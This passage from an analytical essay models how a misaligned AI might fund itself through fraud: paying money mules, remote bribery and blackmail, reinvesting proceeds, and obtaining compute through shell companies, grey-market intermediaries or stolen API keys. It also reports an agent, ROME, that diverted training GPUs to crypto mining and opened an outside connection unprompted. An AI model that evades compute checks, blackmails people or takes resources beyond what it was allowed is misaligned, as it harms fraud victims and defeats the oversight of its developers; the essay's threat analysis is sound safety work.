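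A wife or an old friend is useful as a helper because the boss has other reasons to trust her and other ways to hurt her. Some of the Singaporeans who worked as the bosses' personal assistants were recruited through friends or over drinks, and within a few years they were flying on private planes, according to The Star's *Unmasked* (2026). An AI could offer money and perhaps friendship. If it can win a victim's trust by text over several weeks, it might win an accomplice's trust the same way. It could also hide from some helpers that they were working for a criminal or an AI. But it couldn't easily tell if a helper was about to disappear with the money, or do much about it afterwards.

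Suppose a money mule receives $10,000 at a time and keeps a commission. After each transfer there is a 10% chance that the bank closes the account, which ends the arrangement. An honest mule can therefore expect to handle ten transfers, counting the present one. A mule who steals gets $10,000 once. If *f* is the commission and *q* is the chance of closure, honesty pays when

*f* × $10,000 ÷ *q* > $10,000

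or, more simply, when *f* is greater than *q*. The AI would have to offer a commission of more than 10%.

A criminal ring can make stealing less attractive to a mule by threatening retaliation. If the ring has a one in ten chance of finding a thief, and the mule would pay $50,000 to avoid the retaliation, the threat lowers the expected gain from stealing by $5,000. A commission of just over 5% is then enough to keep the mule honest. On these made-up figures, being unable to threaten anyone costs the AI about five cents of every dollar that passes through a mule.

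A $5,000 deposit from the mule would have the same effect as the threat. Guarantee marketplaces use deposits to get strangers to handle each other's money. Professional launderers can afford one, but someone who lends out a bank account because they are short of cash probably can't. The calculation also assumes that mules think ahead and believe the AI will keep sending them business. If they expect the arrangement to end soon, even 10% won't be enough.

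In the invented example, a mule stole $10 of the victim's $100 and laundering cost another $15. With the same $25 of losses and fees, the AI would keep $60, while the ring kept $25. The AI would keep less than the ring only if its losses and fees rose above $60, which is 2.4 times the ring's. Dishonest accomplices are therefore unlikely to cancel out everything the AI saves on wages, rent and guards.

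Relying on money mules could limit how much money an AI can take in. Finding and replacing mules is slower than starting more instances of the AI, and offering better pay attracts more people who mean to steal from it. Each new mule could also go to the police.

A helper has several reasons to inform on an AI. The US State Department is offering up to $10 million for information that helps it recover the proceeds of cryptocurrency fraud at Tai Chang, a compound in Myanmar. Someone who informs on the armed men there risks their life, while a mule who has only exchanged messages with an AI risks much less. But the mule would have less to tell. He could hand over his own account, some messages and a few cryptocurrency addresses, but he couldn't identify a boss or lead the police to a building. An AI that kept its helpers apart, as Reuter's bookmakers tried to do, might lose only one at a time.

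### Bribery, hired help and blackmail from a distance

An AI could try to bribe officials remotely by sending them cryptocurrency. The official would have to worry that the stranger was an investigator running a sting, and the AI would have no easy way to check that the official did what it paid for. A landlord who has paid the same police chief for years has mostly solved both problems. He can see whether the police raid him, and the chief has a reason to keep him in business because another payment is due next month.

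It is also less clear whom an AI should bribe. A fraud ring can bribe a local police chief to protect its building. The people able to shut an AI down might work for a bank in one country and a hosting company in another, and most of them would never have met anyone who takes bribes for a living. An AI that needed one particular place to tolerate it, for instance because it kept its own machines there, would be more like a fraud ring and would lose more by being unable to bribe officials in person.

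Even a long relationship with officials can stop providing protection. The US forfeiture complaint alleges that Prince Group executives bribed officials for advance word of raids. According to The Bureau's *How a $15 Billion Fujian Scam Empire That Preyed on Americans*, it also alleges that they used their influence to protect the compounds from law enforcement in several countries, including China's Ministry of Public Security. Chen ended up in that ministry's custody in January 2026. If the allegations are right, he had about a decade of protection, which is probably far more than remote payments to strangers could buy.

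The AI could instead hire a fixer to pay bribes or threaten people who steal from it. But it would have only the fixer's word that he had paid a bribe or delivered a threat, and he could keep the bribe money. To check, it would need a second fixer, whom it would have just as little reason to trust. People who sell protection also tend to charge as much as they can get away with, and they can easily overcharge a customer who can't hit back or move to another town.

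Blackmail suits an AI better than violence or in-person bribery, because it takes only information and a way to send a message. Criminals already do it remotely. Treasury officials allege that Prince Group made money from sextortion, in which scammers obtain sexual images and threaten to publish them. Blackmail can also help control partners. In *Codes of the Underworld* (2009), Gambetta describes criminals who give each other incriminating information so that neither will risk betraying the other. An AI that hired a launderer would automatically collect evidence of the launderer's crimes.

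But if the AI sends that evidence to the police, it loses its hold over the launderer, who then has every reason to talk, and it points investigators to the accounts the two shared. A launderer who understood this might ignore the threat. Blackmail also gives people little reason to volunteer anything. An official on a monthly bribe wants the money to continue and may warn of a raid without being asked, while an official who is being blackmailed would probably be glad to see the raid succeed.

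The AI's best option might be to work with an existing fraud ring, which already has mules, launderers and friends in the police. The AI could handle the conversations with victims and take a share of what they paid. It would then benefit from the ring's violence and bribery without arranging either. But the ring would receive the money first, and if it kept everything, the AI would have no court, guards or police to turn to. The AI could stop working, but that would hurt the ring only until it found another model.

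## Does an AI grow faster because it does not spend its proceeds on itself?

Most people who commit fraud want the money for themselves, and they can't put what they spend on themselves into the next fraud. Prosecutors say that Prince Group executives spent some of the group's proceeds on yachts and a Picasso. A misaligned AI has no use for such luxuries, so it could reinvest nearly all of its profit. It would then grow faster than a fraud ring that earned the same return.

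How much faster an AI would grow depends on how much criminals save, which is hard to find out, and on whether extra money would let the AI commit more fraud.

### What criminals do with their money

Some of the best data come from *Profitability, Power, or Proximity?* (Kruisbergen, Kleemans and Kouwenberg, 2014), which examined 150 Dutch police investigations into organised crime and listed the property and companies that the suspects had invested in. It identified 1,196 of these assets in 124 of the cases. A typical case had about five, but a few businessmen in fraud and laundering cases had far more. Fraud and laundering cases were only a quarter of the 124 but accounted for almost half of the assets.

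In *Wages of Crime* (2002), R. T. Naylor argued that criminals spend their profits instead of investing them, because an arrest or a dishonest partner could end their business at any time. The Dutch files record plenty of spending on expensive cars, boats and holidays. But in several cases the same offenders also bought property and companies, because they earned enough to do both.

Buying a house is not reinvestment in crime, because a house doesn't help its owner defraud anyone and so doesn't help the ring grow. By contrast, the files suggest that offenders used at least 53% of the companies for crime, for instance by hiding drugs in a fruit importer's cargo.

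Nobody can work out from these data what share of their proceeds the offenders saved or reinvested, because Kruisbergen and colleagues left out consumption, cash, bank deposits and money that went straight back into crime. The files also cover only the people the police caught and the assets they found.

Asking criminals doesn't help much either. Levi and Soudijn (2020), in *Understanding the laundering of organized crime money*, describe a Dutch project that managed only 25 interviews with prisoners. A group representing former prisoners refused to help, because talking about money was "not done". Offenders have reason to keep quiet, since the authorities may be able to confiscate the money long after a sentence ends. Levi and Soudijn conclude that a large part of the proceeds goes on a hedonistic lifestyle, but some offenders hide cash in the attic, and others use it to pay accomplices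 or finance the next crime. Confiscation records may exaggerate luxury spending, because a flashy car may be what drew the police's attention.

Online criminals seem to spend their money much as other criminals do. *Money talks* (Kruisbergen, Leukfeldt and colleagues, 2019) compared 23 traditional Dutch cases with seven that relied on information technology and found no major differences in spending or investment. In one of the seven, offenders who used malware to steal from online bank accounts spent more than €200,000 on luxury boats. Seven cases are too few for a firm conclusion.

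The criminologist Mike McGuire interviewed 100 cybercriminals for a larger survey, which a security company commissioned. According to the University of Surrey's *New report reveals cybercriminal spending behaviours* (2018), 20% of them spent at least some of their revenue on further crime, such as buying IT equipment. The 20% is a share of the people, not of the money, so criminals as a whole could have reinvested 2% of their proceeds or 50%.

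Some luxury spending is also good for business. Levi and Soudijn point out that a criminal who drives a flashy car and books front-row tables at boxing matches shows potential partners that he is successful and open to illegal deals. An AI would save the price of the car but have to attract accomplices in some other way, probably by paying them more.

The large scam rings may also be thriftier than the average Dutch offender. When the authorities disrupt a syndicate in one place, it immediately reinvests its profits in moving to smaller sites elsewhere, according to JURIST's *UN report exposes explosive growth of Southeast Asian crime syndicates* (2026). In Scoop's *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals*, Benedikt Hofmann of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime describes Asian syndicates expanding around the world, partly as a hedge against further crackdowns. Bosses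 who spent everything on themselves could hardly have paid to replace lost compounds or open additional ones abroad, though only the additional ones make a ring bigger.

### How much difference saving makes

Let *W* be the wealth of a ring or an AI, *r* its monthly return after costs, and *s* the share of the profit that it reinvests. Then

next month's *W* = *W* × (1 + *s* × *r*)

Suppose a fraud ring and an AI each start with $1 million and earn 10% a month. The ring's bosses reinvest 40% of the profit and spend the rest, while the AI reinvests 95%. These shares are assumptions, since nobody has measured the real ones. The ring grows by 4% a month and the AI by 9.5%. After a year, the ring has about $1.6 million and the AI about $3.0 million. After three years, the ring has about $4.1 million and the AI about $26.2 million.

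But no fraud can keep earning 10% a month on unlimited capital, because at some point there aren't enough victims, accounts or money mules. Suppose that neither the ring nor the AI can make more than $150,000 of profit a month, however much it invests. Each reaches that cap once it has $1.5 million, which takes the AI five months and the ring eleven.

| Wealth after | Ring, no cap | AI, no cap | Ring, capped | AI, capped |
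|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1.6 million | $3.0 million | $1.6 million | $2.6 million |
| 2 years | $2.6 million | $8.8 million | $2.3 million | $4.3 million |
| 3 years | $4.1 million | $26.2 million | $3.0 million | $6.0 million |

If there were no cap, the ratio of the AI's wealth to the ring's would keep growing. With the cap, the AI never has more than about 2.4 times the ring's wealth, because both make the same $150,000 a month, of which the AI saves $142,500 and the ring saves $60,000. By the end of the third year, the AI has $6.0 million, but its fraud can't use about $4.5 million of it.

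The AI could invest the surplus elsewhere. Sophos' *Beyond the kill chain*, a series on what cybercriminals do with their money, describes forum posts that offer investments in other people's cybercrime. To accept such an offer, the AI would have to trust strangers with its money. Lawful investments would be safer, but their return would be much closer to 10% a year than 10% a month.

A fraud that runs on cheap conversation probably soon reaches a size where more money doesn't help it grow. Each of Squire's simulated conversations cost 1.5 cents, so $1 million would pay for more than 60 million of them. An AI would run out of accounts and money mules long before it ran out of money for tokens. Reinvesting would therefore help it most in the first few weeks, or in frauds that are expensive to set up. A human ring has to pay for buildings and recruits before it earns anything, so it might gain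 more from thrift than an AI would.

### What an AI has to spend on itself

An AI doesn't eat or pay rent on a flat, but running it costs money. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, analyse AI systems that could pay for their own operation without any human involvement. Such an agent breaks even over a given period, such as a week, when

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transactions + retries

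In the formula, "tools" means outside services that the agent pays to use, "cloud" means rented servers and storage, "transactions" means fees for cryptocurrency payments, and "retries" means spending on failed attempts. A fraudster would also have costs from laundering, thefts by mules and replacing closed accounts, which the formula does not include.

These costs matter most to an AI that is still small. Qu and colleagues cite one developer's claim that its model can run for about a dollar an hour, or $720 for a month without a break. Suppose that an AI has $10,000 and earns 10% a month before running costs. It earns $1,000, spends $720 to keep running, and has $280 left, so its wealth grows by 2.8% that month. That is slower than the ring whose bosses spend 60% of the profit. If the AI had less than $7,200, its wealth would shrink. For an AI with $1 million, $720 would hardly matter, though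 by then it would probably be paying to run many instances.

Human workers need food and beds even when business is bad, whereas an AI can switch off most of its instances and pay almost nothing until things improve. Qu and colleagues make a related point to people who doubt that an agent could ever support itself, arguing that it would only need to be profitable in one narrow line of work or during occasional good periods. This seems right about survival, but an agent that survives on occasional good periods isn't growing by 9.5% a month.

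There is little evidence that agents can meet the condition for long, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge. They know of no comprehensive benchmark that measures an agent's revenue and costs together. They report that a leading agent succeeded on 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test built from freelance projects. Models have improved since then, and a fraudster doesn't have to deliver the work, so the figure is a poor guide to what an AI could earn by fraud. They also mention a LinkedIn user who says his agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Running that agent all week at a dollar an hour would have cost $168.

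*AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) tested AI agents that were charged for staying alive. Groups of six lived in simulated worlds for up to 25 days. Each agent started with 38 units of "energy" and was charged 3 units a day, plus 0.08 each time it called its model. The agents could bring new energy into their world only by solving cybersecurity puzzles. Across the 12 main worlds, they earned 944 units and were charged about 3,840, so they earned only about a quarter of what they needed. The average agent lasted 11 days, while one that earned nothing and never called its model would have lasted nearly 13.

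The agents failed even though they could have supported themselves by solving most of the puzzles. The puzzles on offer each day were worth 70 units, while six agents paid 18 units a day plus the price of their calls. But Zhang and Shang set the prices themselves, and they wanted to study how agents trade and hold elections, not whether they can make a profit. Solving cybersecurity puzzles is also very different from persuading a stranger to pay for delivery. The result is a reason not to assume that an agent will cover its costs just because it could, but it is weak evidence about fraud, where the conversations at least are very cheap.

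### Does the AI's own aim use up money?

A misaligned AI has a goal, and achieving it may be expensive. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips will eventually have to buy steel, and it can't reinvest that money in fraud any more than a human fraudster can reinvest what he spends on a Picasso. If the AI reinvests 95% of its profit, it is putting off buying what its goal requires.

Whether the AI should wait depends partly on how safe its money is. Suppose its wealth grows by 10% a month, but each month there is some chance that it loses everything, perhaps because an exchange freezes its funds. If it waits a month, each dollar becomes either $1.10 or nothing. If it only wants as many paperclips as possible, waiting is better on average only when the chance of losing everything is below about 9%. If the risk is higher, it should buy the steel now, for the same reason Naylor's criminals spend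 their money while they can.

The cap on profit makes waiting less attractive. Once the AI has more money than its fraud can use, the surplus earns nothing, and even a small risk of losing it is a reason to spend it. At that point, a paperclip-making AI might spend as freely as a crime boss. An AI that wants as many copies of itself as possible is harder to classify, because each new copy is both something it wants and a worker.

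Some of the profit might also go to people. Qu and colleagues expect that early self-funding agents will probably share revenue with their developers, since this gives the developers a reason to build them. A misaligned AI that had escaped from its developers could keep the developers' share, but one still hiding its aims from them might have to keep paying them.

Saving more of its income would not make an AI earn more from each victim. In the invented example of a $100 loss, the ring nets $25, and the AI would net $60 if its fees and losses were no higher than the ring's. If the bosses reinvest 40% of their income, they put back $10, while an AI that reinvests 95% puts back $57, or 5.7 times as much. Lower costs and the higher reinvestment rate contribute about equally to this difference, since the AI earns 2.4 times as much and reinvests a share about 2.4 times as large. But only the lower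 costs belong in an estimate of what the AI could earn from a given fraud, because it nets $60 whether it saves the money or spends it.

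## Would an AI need money, or computing power?

A crime boss can spend money almost anywhere, but a misaligned AI would probably want to spend much of its money on compute, which has far fewer sellers. In 2026 those sellers had little spare capacity, and some of them had to find out more about their customers.

How much this lowers the value of a dollar from fraud depends on what the AI wants the compute for. It might want to keep a few instances running, which costs thousands of dollars a year. It might instead want to run very many instances, or to spend many millions training a stronger successor.

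### The price of each use

Most AI work runs on chips called GPUs, and the usual unit of compute is one GPU rented for one hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two mid-October 2026 prices for the H100, an older Nvidia chip still in wide use. An index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The index gives more weight to large rentals, so a small or unknown customer would probably pay closer to the advertised price.

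At $2.74 an hour, one H100 costs about $24,000 a year. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that a rented H100 under an ordinary load can run gpt-oss-120b for $0.64 per million tokens of output. Anyone with the hardware can run this model because it is open-weight, meaning that its developer has published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). An instance that wrote 50 tokens a second all year would produce about 1.6 billion tokens, at a cost of about $1,000. One chip could therefore run about two dozen instances at once.

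Even a small fraud could pay for that. The year's rent on one H100 equals about 340 of the $70 delivery fees in Squire's marketplace scam, before other costs. But gpt-oss-120b is cheap to run because it uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters for each token. A model able to run a fraud business by itself might well cost more. Qu and colleagues cite a cost of a dollar an hour for one instance, which comes to $8,760 a year.

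This all assumes the AI has a copy of its own weights. Ornn notes that closed models run only where their developers have authorised them. Without its weights, an AI could rent GPUs but could run only other people's models on them. It would have to buy more instances of itself from its developer, while hiding its aims from that developer.

Suppose an AI has $1 million to spend on running very many instances of itself. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, it could buy 500,000 GPU-hours, enough to run about 57 GPUs for a year. That price was roughly right at the start of 2026. *Какая амортизация GPU* (2026), a Russian news item based on figures from the price tracker Silicon Data, puts the H100 at just under $2 in January and close to $3 by August. The cloud company Nebius raised its list price to $4.50 in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator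 Hikes Prices*.

| Price of one H100 for an hour | Hours for $1 million | GPUs for a year |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 (assumed) | 500,000 | 57 |
| $2.74 (completed rentals, October 2026) | 365,000 | 42 |
| $3.53 (median advertised price, October 2026) | 283,000 | 32 |
| $4.50 (Nebius list price, October 2026) | 222,000 | 25 |

The 42 GPUs in the second row could run about 1,000 instances of gpt-oss-120b. At a dollar an hour per instance, the same $1 million would pay for 114 instances for a year. For comparison, the scam division in Myanmar had about 300 people.

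Training a stronger successor is different because it needs many chips at the same time, with fast connections between them. If the AI spent its $1 million all at once, it could rent 750 H100s for about 20 days. A hypothetical training run on 10,000 H100s for 90 days would cost about $59 million, not counting earlier experiments or failed runs.

An AI could build a successor from an existing model. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a team affiliated with Alibaba, describes an agent called ROME, which the team made by training an existing open model on about 800 billion more tokens before the final stages of training. ROME did better than models of similar size on tests of computer work. An AI might improve itself this way for much less than the cost of a new model, but to overtake the best commercial models it would have to compete with their developers for compute. It would also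 have to make sure the successor shared its aims, a problem its own developers had failed to solve.

### How $1 million compares with what the industry spends

Data-centre operators often price their contracts by electrical power. In NewsBreak's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, the data-centre company IREN reports contracts worth $22 million a year per megawatt on a five-year term, and more than $40 million on a shorter one. At the five-year rate, a one-gigawatt site, about the size of the largest AI data centres, would cost $22 billion a year to rent, so an AI with $1 million could rent it for 24 minutes.

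The largest firms spend far more than that. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the guidance from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and gets $720–740 billion of capital spending for 2026. At the midpoint, they spend $1 million every 43 seconds. The comparison is imperfect, because capital spending buys things that last for years and some of it has nothing to do with AI, but the gap is too large for any reasonable correction to close.

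A more ambitious AI still looks small next to the four firms. A division of 300 that brought in $30 million a year and had no costs could rent about 1,250 H100s. Even if an AI took the entire fraud market, which earlier estimates put at $20–60 billion, it would have about 3–8% of what those firms are spending. The firms' budgets are also growing. According to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, SpaceX alone plans to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centres.

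So fraud could plausibly pay for thousands of instances, but it is a poor way to outcompete the largest AI developers. An AI that needed only to survive, or to run a large criminal business, wouldn't have to outcompete them.

### From criminal cash to compute

The AI could rent compute, buy hardware, or pay someone else to do either. It would already have lost some of the money to laundering, and each option adds its own costs.

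Renting is the simplest way to get computing power, because the owner of the chips handles the building, electricity and repairs. But the owner can also close the account. Whether a supplier asks who its customer is depends partly on the supplier and partly on the law. In November 2026, the US Department of Commerce issued a rule that requires suppliers to get a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives companies from China and certain other countries remote access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the threshold as the equivalent of about 750 H100s, which would cost around $18 million a year to rent.

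The rule also covers access through an intermediary, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers are from the listed countries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that it counts as a warning sign if the data centre's operator can't or won't say.

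The rule doesn't make every customer prove its identity, and someone renting 42 GPUs is far below the threshold. It would affect a misaligned AI mainly by accident. A data centre that has to establish who owns its large customers will also ask who owns an AI's shell company, and the AI would need a person to name. Such checks can fail. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that restricted Nvidia chips recently turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom. But the customers who get past the checks tend to be companies with staff, lawyers and a business to show.

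A customer who passes the checks may still find nothing to rent. Ornn estimates that use of the A100, an even older chip, rose from 74% of listed on-demand capacity in March 2026 to 90% in September. Much of the new capacity goes to buyers who commit years ahead. One of IREN's five-year customers is prepaying about 90% of the cost of the GPUs. An AI with a few million dollars and no corporate history would struggle to outbid such a customer.

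The shortage also makes saving up costly. An AI that put aside $1 million in January 2026 could have rented about 500,000 GPU-hours then, but only 365,000 by October. The January and October prices come from different trackers, so the 27% drop is approximate, and rents don't always rise. But Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). At that rate, a dollar would buy about 2.5 times as many tokens. Holding cash therefore hurts an AI that wants GPUs for training much more than one that only wants to buy conversations.

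Buying hardware removes the risk that a provider closes the account. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026), which relays reporting by the South China Morning Post, gives a US price of $770,000 to $1.2 million for a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. The AI's $1 million would buy roughly one server. Renting eight B300s at the American rate of $7.19 an hour each would use up that $1 million in about two years.

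A server also needs a delivery address, space, cooling, a good deal of electricity, and a person to plug it in. One server could sit in rented space, but a large cluster needs a data centre. IREN says it took about 14 months to go from groundworks to a working cluster at one site, and quotes an industry average of 18 months for a 50-megawatt building alone. An AI with its own cluster would therefore have a physical site that investigators could visit, similar to the compounds it was supposed not to need.

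An AI can solve the identity problem by paying an intermediary and using someone else's identity. The best indication of the price comes from the Chinese grey market for chips that the US bars buyers there from getting. The eight-chip server costs about $3 million there, or 2.5 to 4 times the American price, and delivery takes several weeks or more. If an AI paid the same premium on the $2.74 an hour it costs to rent an H100, its $1 million would rent only 10 to 17 of them for a year instead of 42.

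An AI might pay a smaller premium, because this one reflects an export ban and a national shortage, and an AI could deal with a front company in a country where the chips are legal. But an AI would be less able than a Chinese technology firm to complain if the chips never arrived. It would have the same trouble with a compute broker as with a money mule, and the broker would handle larger sums.

Buying computing power is probably easier to police than the fraud that pays for it. Fraud has millions of potential victims, and no authority can watch them all. Far fewer companies have thousands of GPUs to rent, and each has billing records and can see when a customer's machines run at full capacity for months. This makes it hard for an AI to buy a lot of computing power unnoticed, though buying a little is much easier.

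### Taking compute directly

An AI that stole compute would not have to deal with sellers. Human thieves already steal compute, but most can't use it themselves and have to turn it into money, which they do very inefficiently.

Thieves have usually turned stolen computing power into money by mining cryptocurrency, which means earning coins by doing calculations for a blockchain. This can lose most of the computing power's value. According to the security company Sysdig's *2022 Cloud-Native Threat Report*, a group called TeamTNT mined about $8,100 worth of cryptocurrency on stolen cloud machines, which cost the victims more than $430,000, or about $53 for every $1 mined.

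This ratio comes from a single campaign, though people often repeat it as a general fact about stolen compute. Infosecurity Magazine's *Crypto-Thieves Cost Victims 53 Times What They Make* reports that Sysdig found the money in ten cryptocurrency wallets and that there may have been others. According to Dark Reading's *Container Supply Chain Attacks Cash In on Cryptojacking*, Sysdig calculated that mining one coin of Monero on a rented Amazon machine cost the victim $11,000. The $430,000 is about 39 times that, so it looks like an estimate based on the number of coins rather than a total of actual bills. In that case, undiscovered wallets would raise both sums without changing the ratio, but if the price of Monero doubled and nothing else changed, the ratio would fall to about 27.

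An AI that used $430,000 of stolen computing time to mine cryptocurrency, then spent the $8,100 it earned on rented compute, would end up with less than 2% of what it had taken. It would do far better to run itself on the stolen machines if they were suitable, but many wouldn't be. Monero can be mined on ordinary processors, which are bad at running large models, and the computing time TeamTNT stole was spread over more than 10,000 machines. The ratio of about 53 to 1 between the two sums is therefore closer to an upper limit on the AI's advantage from using the machines directly than to an estimate of it.

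More recently, thieves have stolen the use of AI models. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) summarises research by Google and its subsidiary Mandiant on criminals who run models through companies' cloud accounts, sometimes leaving bills of up to $1 million. In one case, a thief made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. The access went to Jet Night, a service that sells unlimited use for about $60 a month, while a comparable legal subscription costs $100 to $250. Jet Night would have to sell almost 17,000 monthly subscriptions to take in $1 million, about what the victim lost.

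Small teams can be victims too. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that someone used a stolen key belonging to three developers in Mexico to run up a bill of about $82,000 in two days. The team normally paid about $180 a month for AI services.

Stealing computing power sometimes takes no cash from the victim. Human attackers stole a key from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR lost no cash. An AI could have used all of the stolen computing power, but the theft would add nothing to a statistic that counts money leaving victims' accounts, and only the resale price to one that counts what thieves earn.

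List prices, however, overstate what such access is worth to an AI. Ornn finds that the cheapest open-weight model of similar measured ability completes a task for about a fifth of the price of a closed one. Stealing $1 million of access to closed models might therefore save an AI only $200,000. Stolen access also doesn't last, because victims cancel the key when they notice the bill. This is probably why Jet Night has had several outages. The thieves who stole from METR kept their access for three weeks, partly because METR's researchers use models so heavily that the theft didn't stand out.

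A stolen key also lets the thief use only the models it unlocks. If those include the AI's own model, the AI gets more instances of itself, running on its developer's servers. Otherwise, the AI gets a capable assistant that may refuse to help and has no reason to share its aims. Such an assistant would still be good enough to write to victims, as eight of Squire's ten models were.

### The agent that mined during training

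The closest thing to a real case of an AI taking computing power is the one Marino and Juels cite, involving ROME, an agent from an Alibaba-affiliated team. The story reached the press in March 2026. The team's own account, in *Let It Flow*, is short and leaves many questions unanswered.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from the servers used to train the agent. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, and some came from attempts to reach internal systems. The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular times across different training runs. When the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. They also found in the logs that the agent itself had started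 the steps that led to the traffic.

The agent had diverted some of the GPUs to mining. In another incident, which the team calls the most striking, it opened a connection from inside the company's cloud to an outside machine. The team doesn't say that the connection was related to the mining, though later summaries tend to describe the two as one incident. Neither action was requested in the prompts or needed for the tasks.

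This is good evidence that an agent can start using compute for something its developers never intended, without any person telling it to, but much weaker evidence about motive. The team doesn't report how much the agent mined, whose wallet the coins went to, or whether the agent ever tried to spend them. The team also doesn't identify any goal the coins would have served, although it calls the behaviours "instrumental side effects" of training, which might suggest an agent gathering resources for a purpose. An agent tries many actions during training, and mining instructions are common online, so the agent may have followed some without any plan for the proceeds. It may also have run code that someone else had written to mine cryptocurrency.

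Mining was also an odd choice if the AI wanted compute, because it already had GPUs and was trading their use for money, normally at a terrible rate. It also took the GPUs away from its own training. Mining could still make sense for an agent that expected to leave, because it could take cryptocurrency with it but not a GPU. Nothing in the account shows that the agent reasoned this way. Evidence of motive might be a record of the agent choosing a wallet it controlled and later paying for a server.

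The account comes only from the developers. Axios asked the team and Alibaba for comment for its article *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* but got no immediate reply.

### Where cash is worth more than compute

Someone could object that the distinction between money and computing power hardly matters, because money can buy everything else. It can pay for computing time one month and a lawyer the next. Stolen computing time can't be used to pay a money mule, and the mining figures show that it may bring in little cash.

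This is right for an AI that already has enough compute, and an AI that lives by fraud would probably reach that point quickly. Once it has enough instances but too few money mules, raising the mules' pay will help it more than buying another GPU. It can also spend money on companies, accountants, advertising, political donations and people to do physical work. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips will need steel more than GPUs.

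The objection fails when the AI is limited by compute and sellers won't sell it any at the market price. An AI trying to train a successor would probably be in that position. If it has to pay an intermediary four times the market price, $1 million buys only $250,000 worth of compute, and the intermediary may have only a limited amount to sell. So the value of fraud income to an AI depends on what it buys and how much. A dollar buys about a dollar's worth of labor, or of compute for the first few instances, but by the ten-thousandth GPU it might buy a quarter of that or nothing.

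## Does the threat of punishment limit an AI as it limits a fraud ring?

Fraud rings would probably earn more if nobody tried to catch them, because they pay for protection, move when the police close a site, and spend money to hide what they earn. An AI can't go to prison, so it might take risks that a human criminal wouldn't. But it can lose its funds, its machines and eventually every copy of itself, and it may care about that more than a criminal cares about a few years in prison.

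### When a crime pays

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, modelled crime as a gamble. Let *Y* be what the offender gains, *p* the probability of conviction, and *f* the cost of the punishment to the offender, in money. For someone who cares only about the average result, the crime pays when

*Y* > *p* × *f*

The offender must also have no better use for the time. Becker calculates the cost of prison to an offender by adding lost earnings to the value the offender places on lost freedom and consumption. An AI that someone switches off also loses earnings, but it has no equivalent to the loss of freedom and consumption unless its aims give it one.

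The model fits the bosses of a ring better than it fits many of the workers. A trafficked worker who faces a beating for missing a target has little choice about committing fraud, so a longer prison sentence would hardly change what he does.

In the formula, doubling *p* has the same effect as doubling *f*, but *Deterrence*, Nagin's review of the evidence, concludes that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Tougher sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect, and offending in Florida barely fell when people turned 18 and became subject to adult courts. California's "three strikes" law did better. Arrest rates were about 20% lower among people who faced 25 years or more in prison for another serious conviction than among similar people with one strike fewer. By contrast, the near-certain prospect of a short time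 in jail gave people a powerful incentive to pay overdue fines. None of these studies concerned online fraud, where offenders may think further ahead than the average gun offender.

An AI may not share this human pattern. Nagin suggests that people fear arrest partly because their friends and family would condemn them, which an AI has no reason to worry about. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the US National Institute of Justice, gives another explanation, which is that criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes. An AI could look them up. Becker's own explanation is that offenders like risk, and nobody knows whether a misaligned AI would. So a severe penalty might deter an AI more than it deters people, if one applied to it.

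Detection would still matter a great deal for an AI, because punishment may follow almost immediately. An arrested person usually faces a long legal process, but a bank can freeze an account and a hosting company can switch off a server on suspicion alone.

### One fraud, two offenders

Suppose a person and an AI each consider a fraud that would bring in $50,000. All the figures that follow are invented.

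The person faces a 5% chance of three years in prison. He would lose $40,000 a year in earnings and would pay another $60,000 a year to stay free, so prison would cost him $300,000. His expected loss from punishment is therefore $15,000, which still leaves him an expected net gain of $35,000 from the crime. He would expect to lose money only if the chance of prison rose above about 17%.

The AI faces a 30% chance that someone traces the fraud to one of its instances. It would then lose $20,000 in frozen accounts and spend $5,000 on setting up a replacement. The expected cost is 30% of $25,000, or $7,500, which leaves an expected profit of $42,500 from the $50,000 fraud. Detection is six times as likely for the AI as prison is for the person, but the AI's expected punishment is half as large. Even if detection were certain, the AI would still gain $25,000.

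This calculation assumes that the worst outcome for the AI is losing one instance, which is why the AI looks almost impossible to deter. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the investigation exposes everything and the AI loses all its copies and funds. If it values its future at $10 million, this risk alone costs it $100,000 on average, so it should turn down the fraud, which the person would still commit. The fraud is worthwhile for the AI only if it values its future at less than $4.25 million.

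| | Person | AI that risks one instance | AI that risks everything |
|---|---|---|---|
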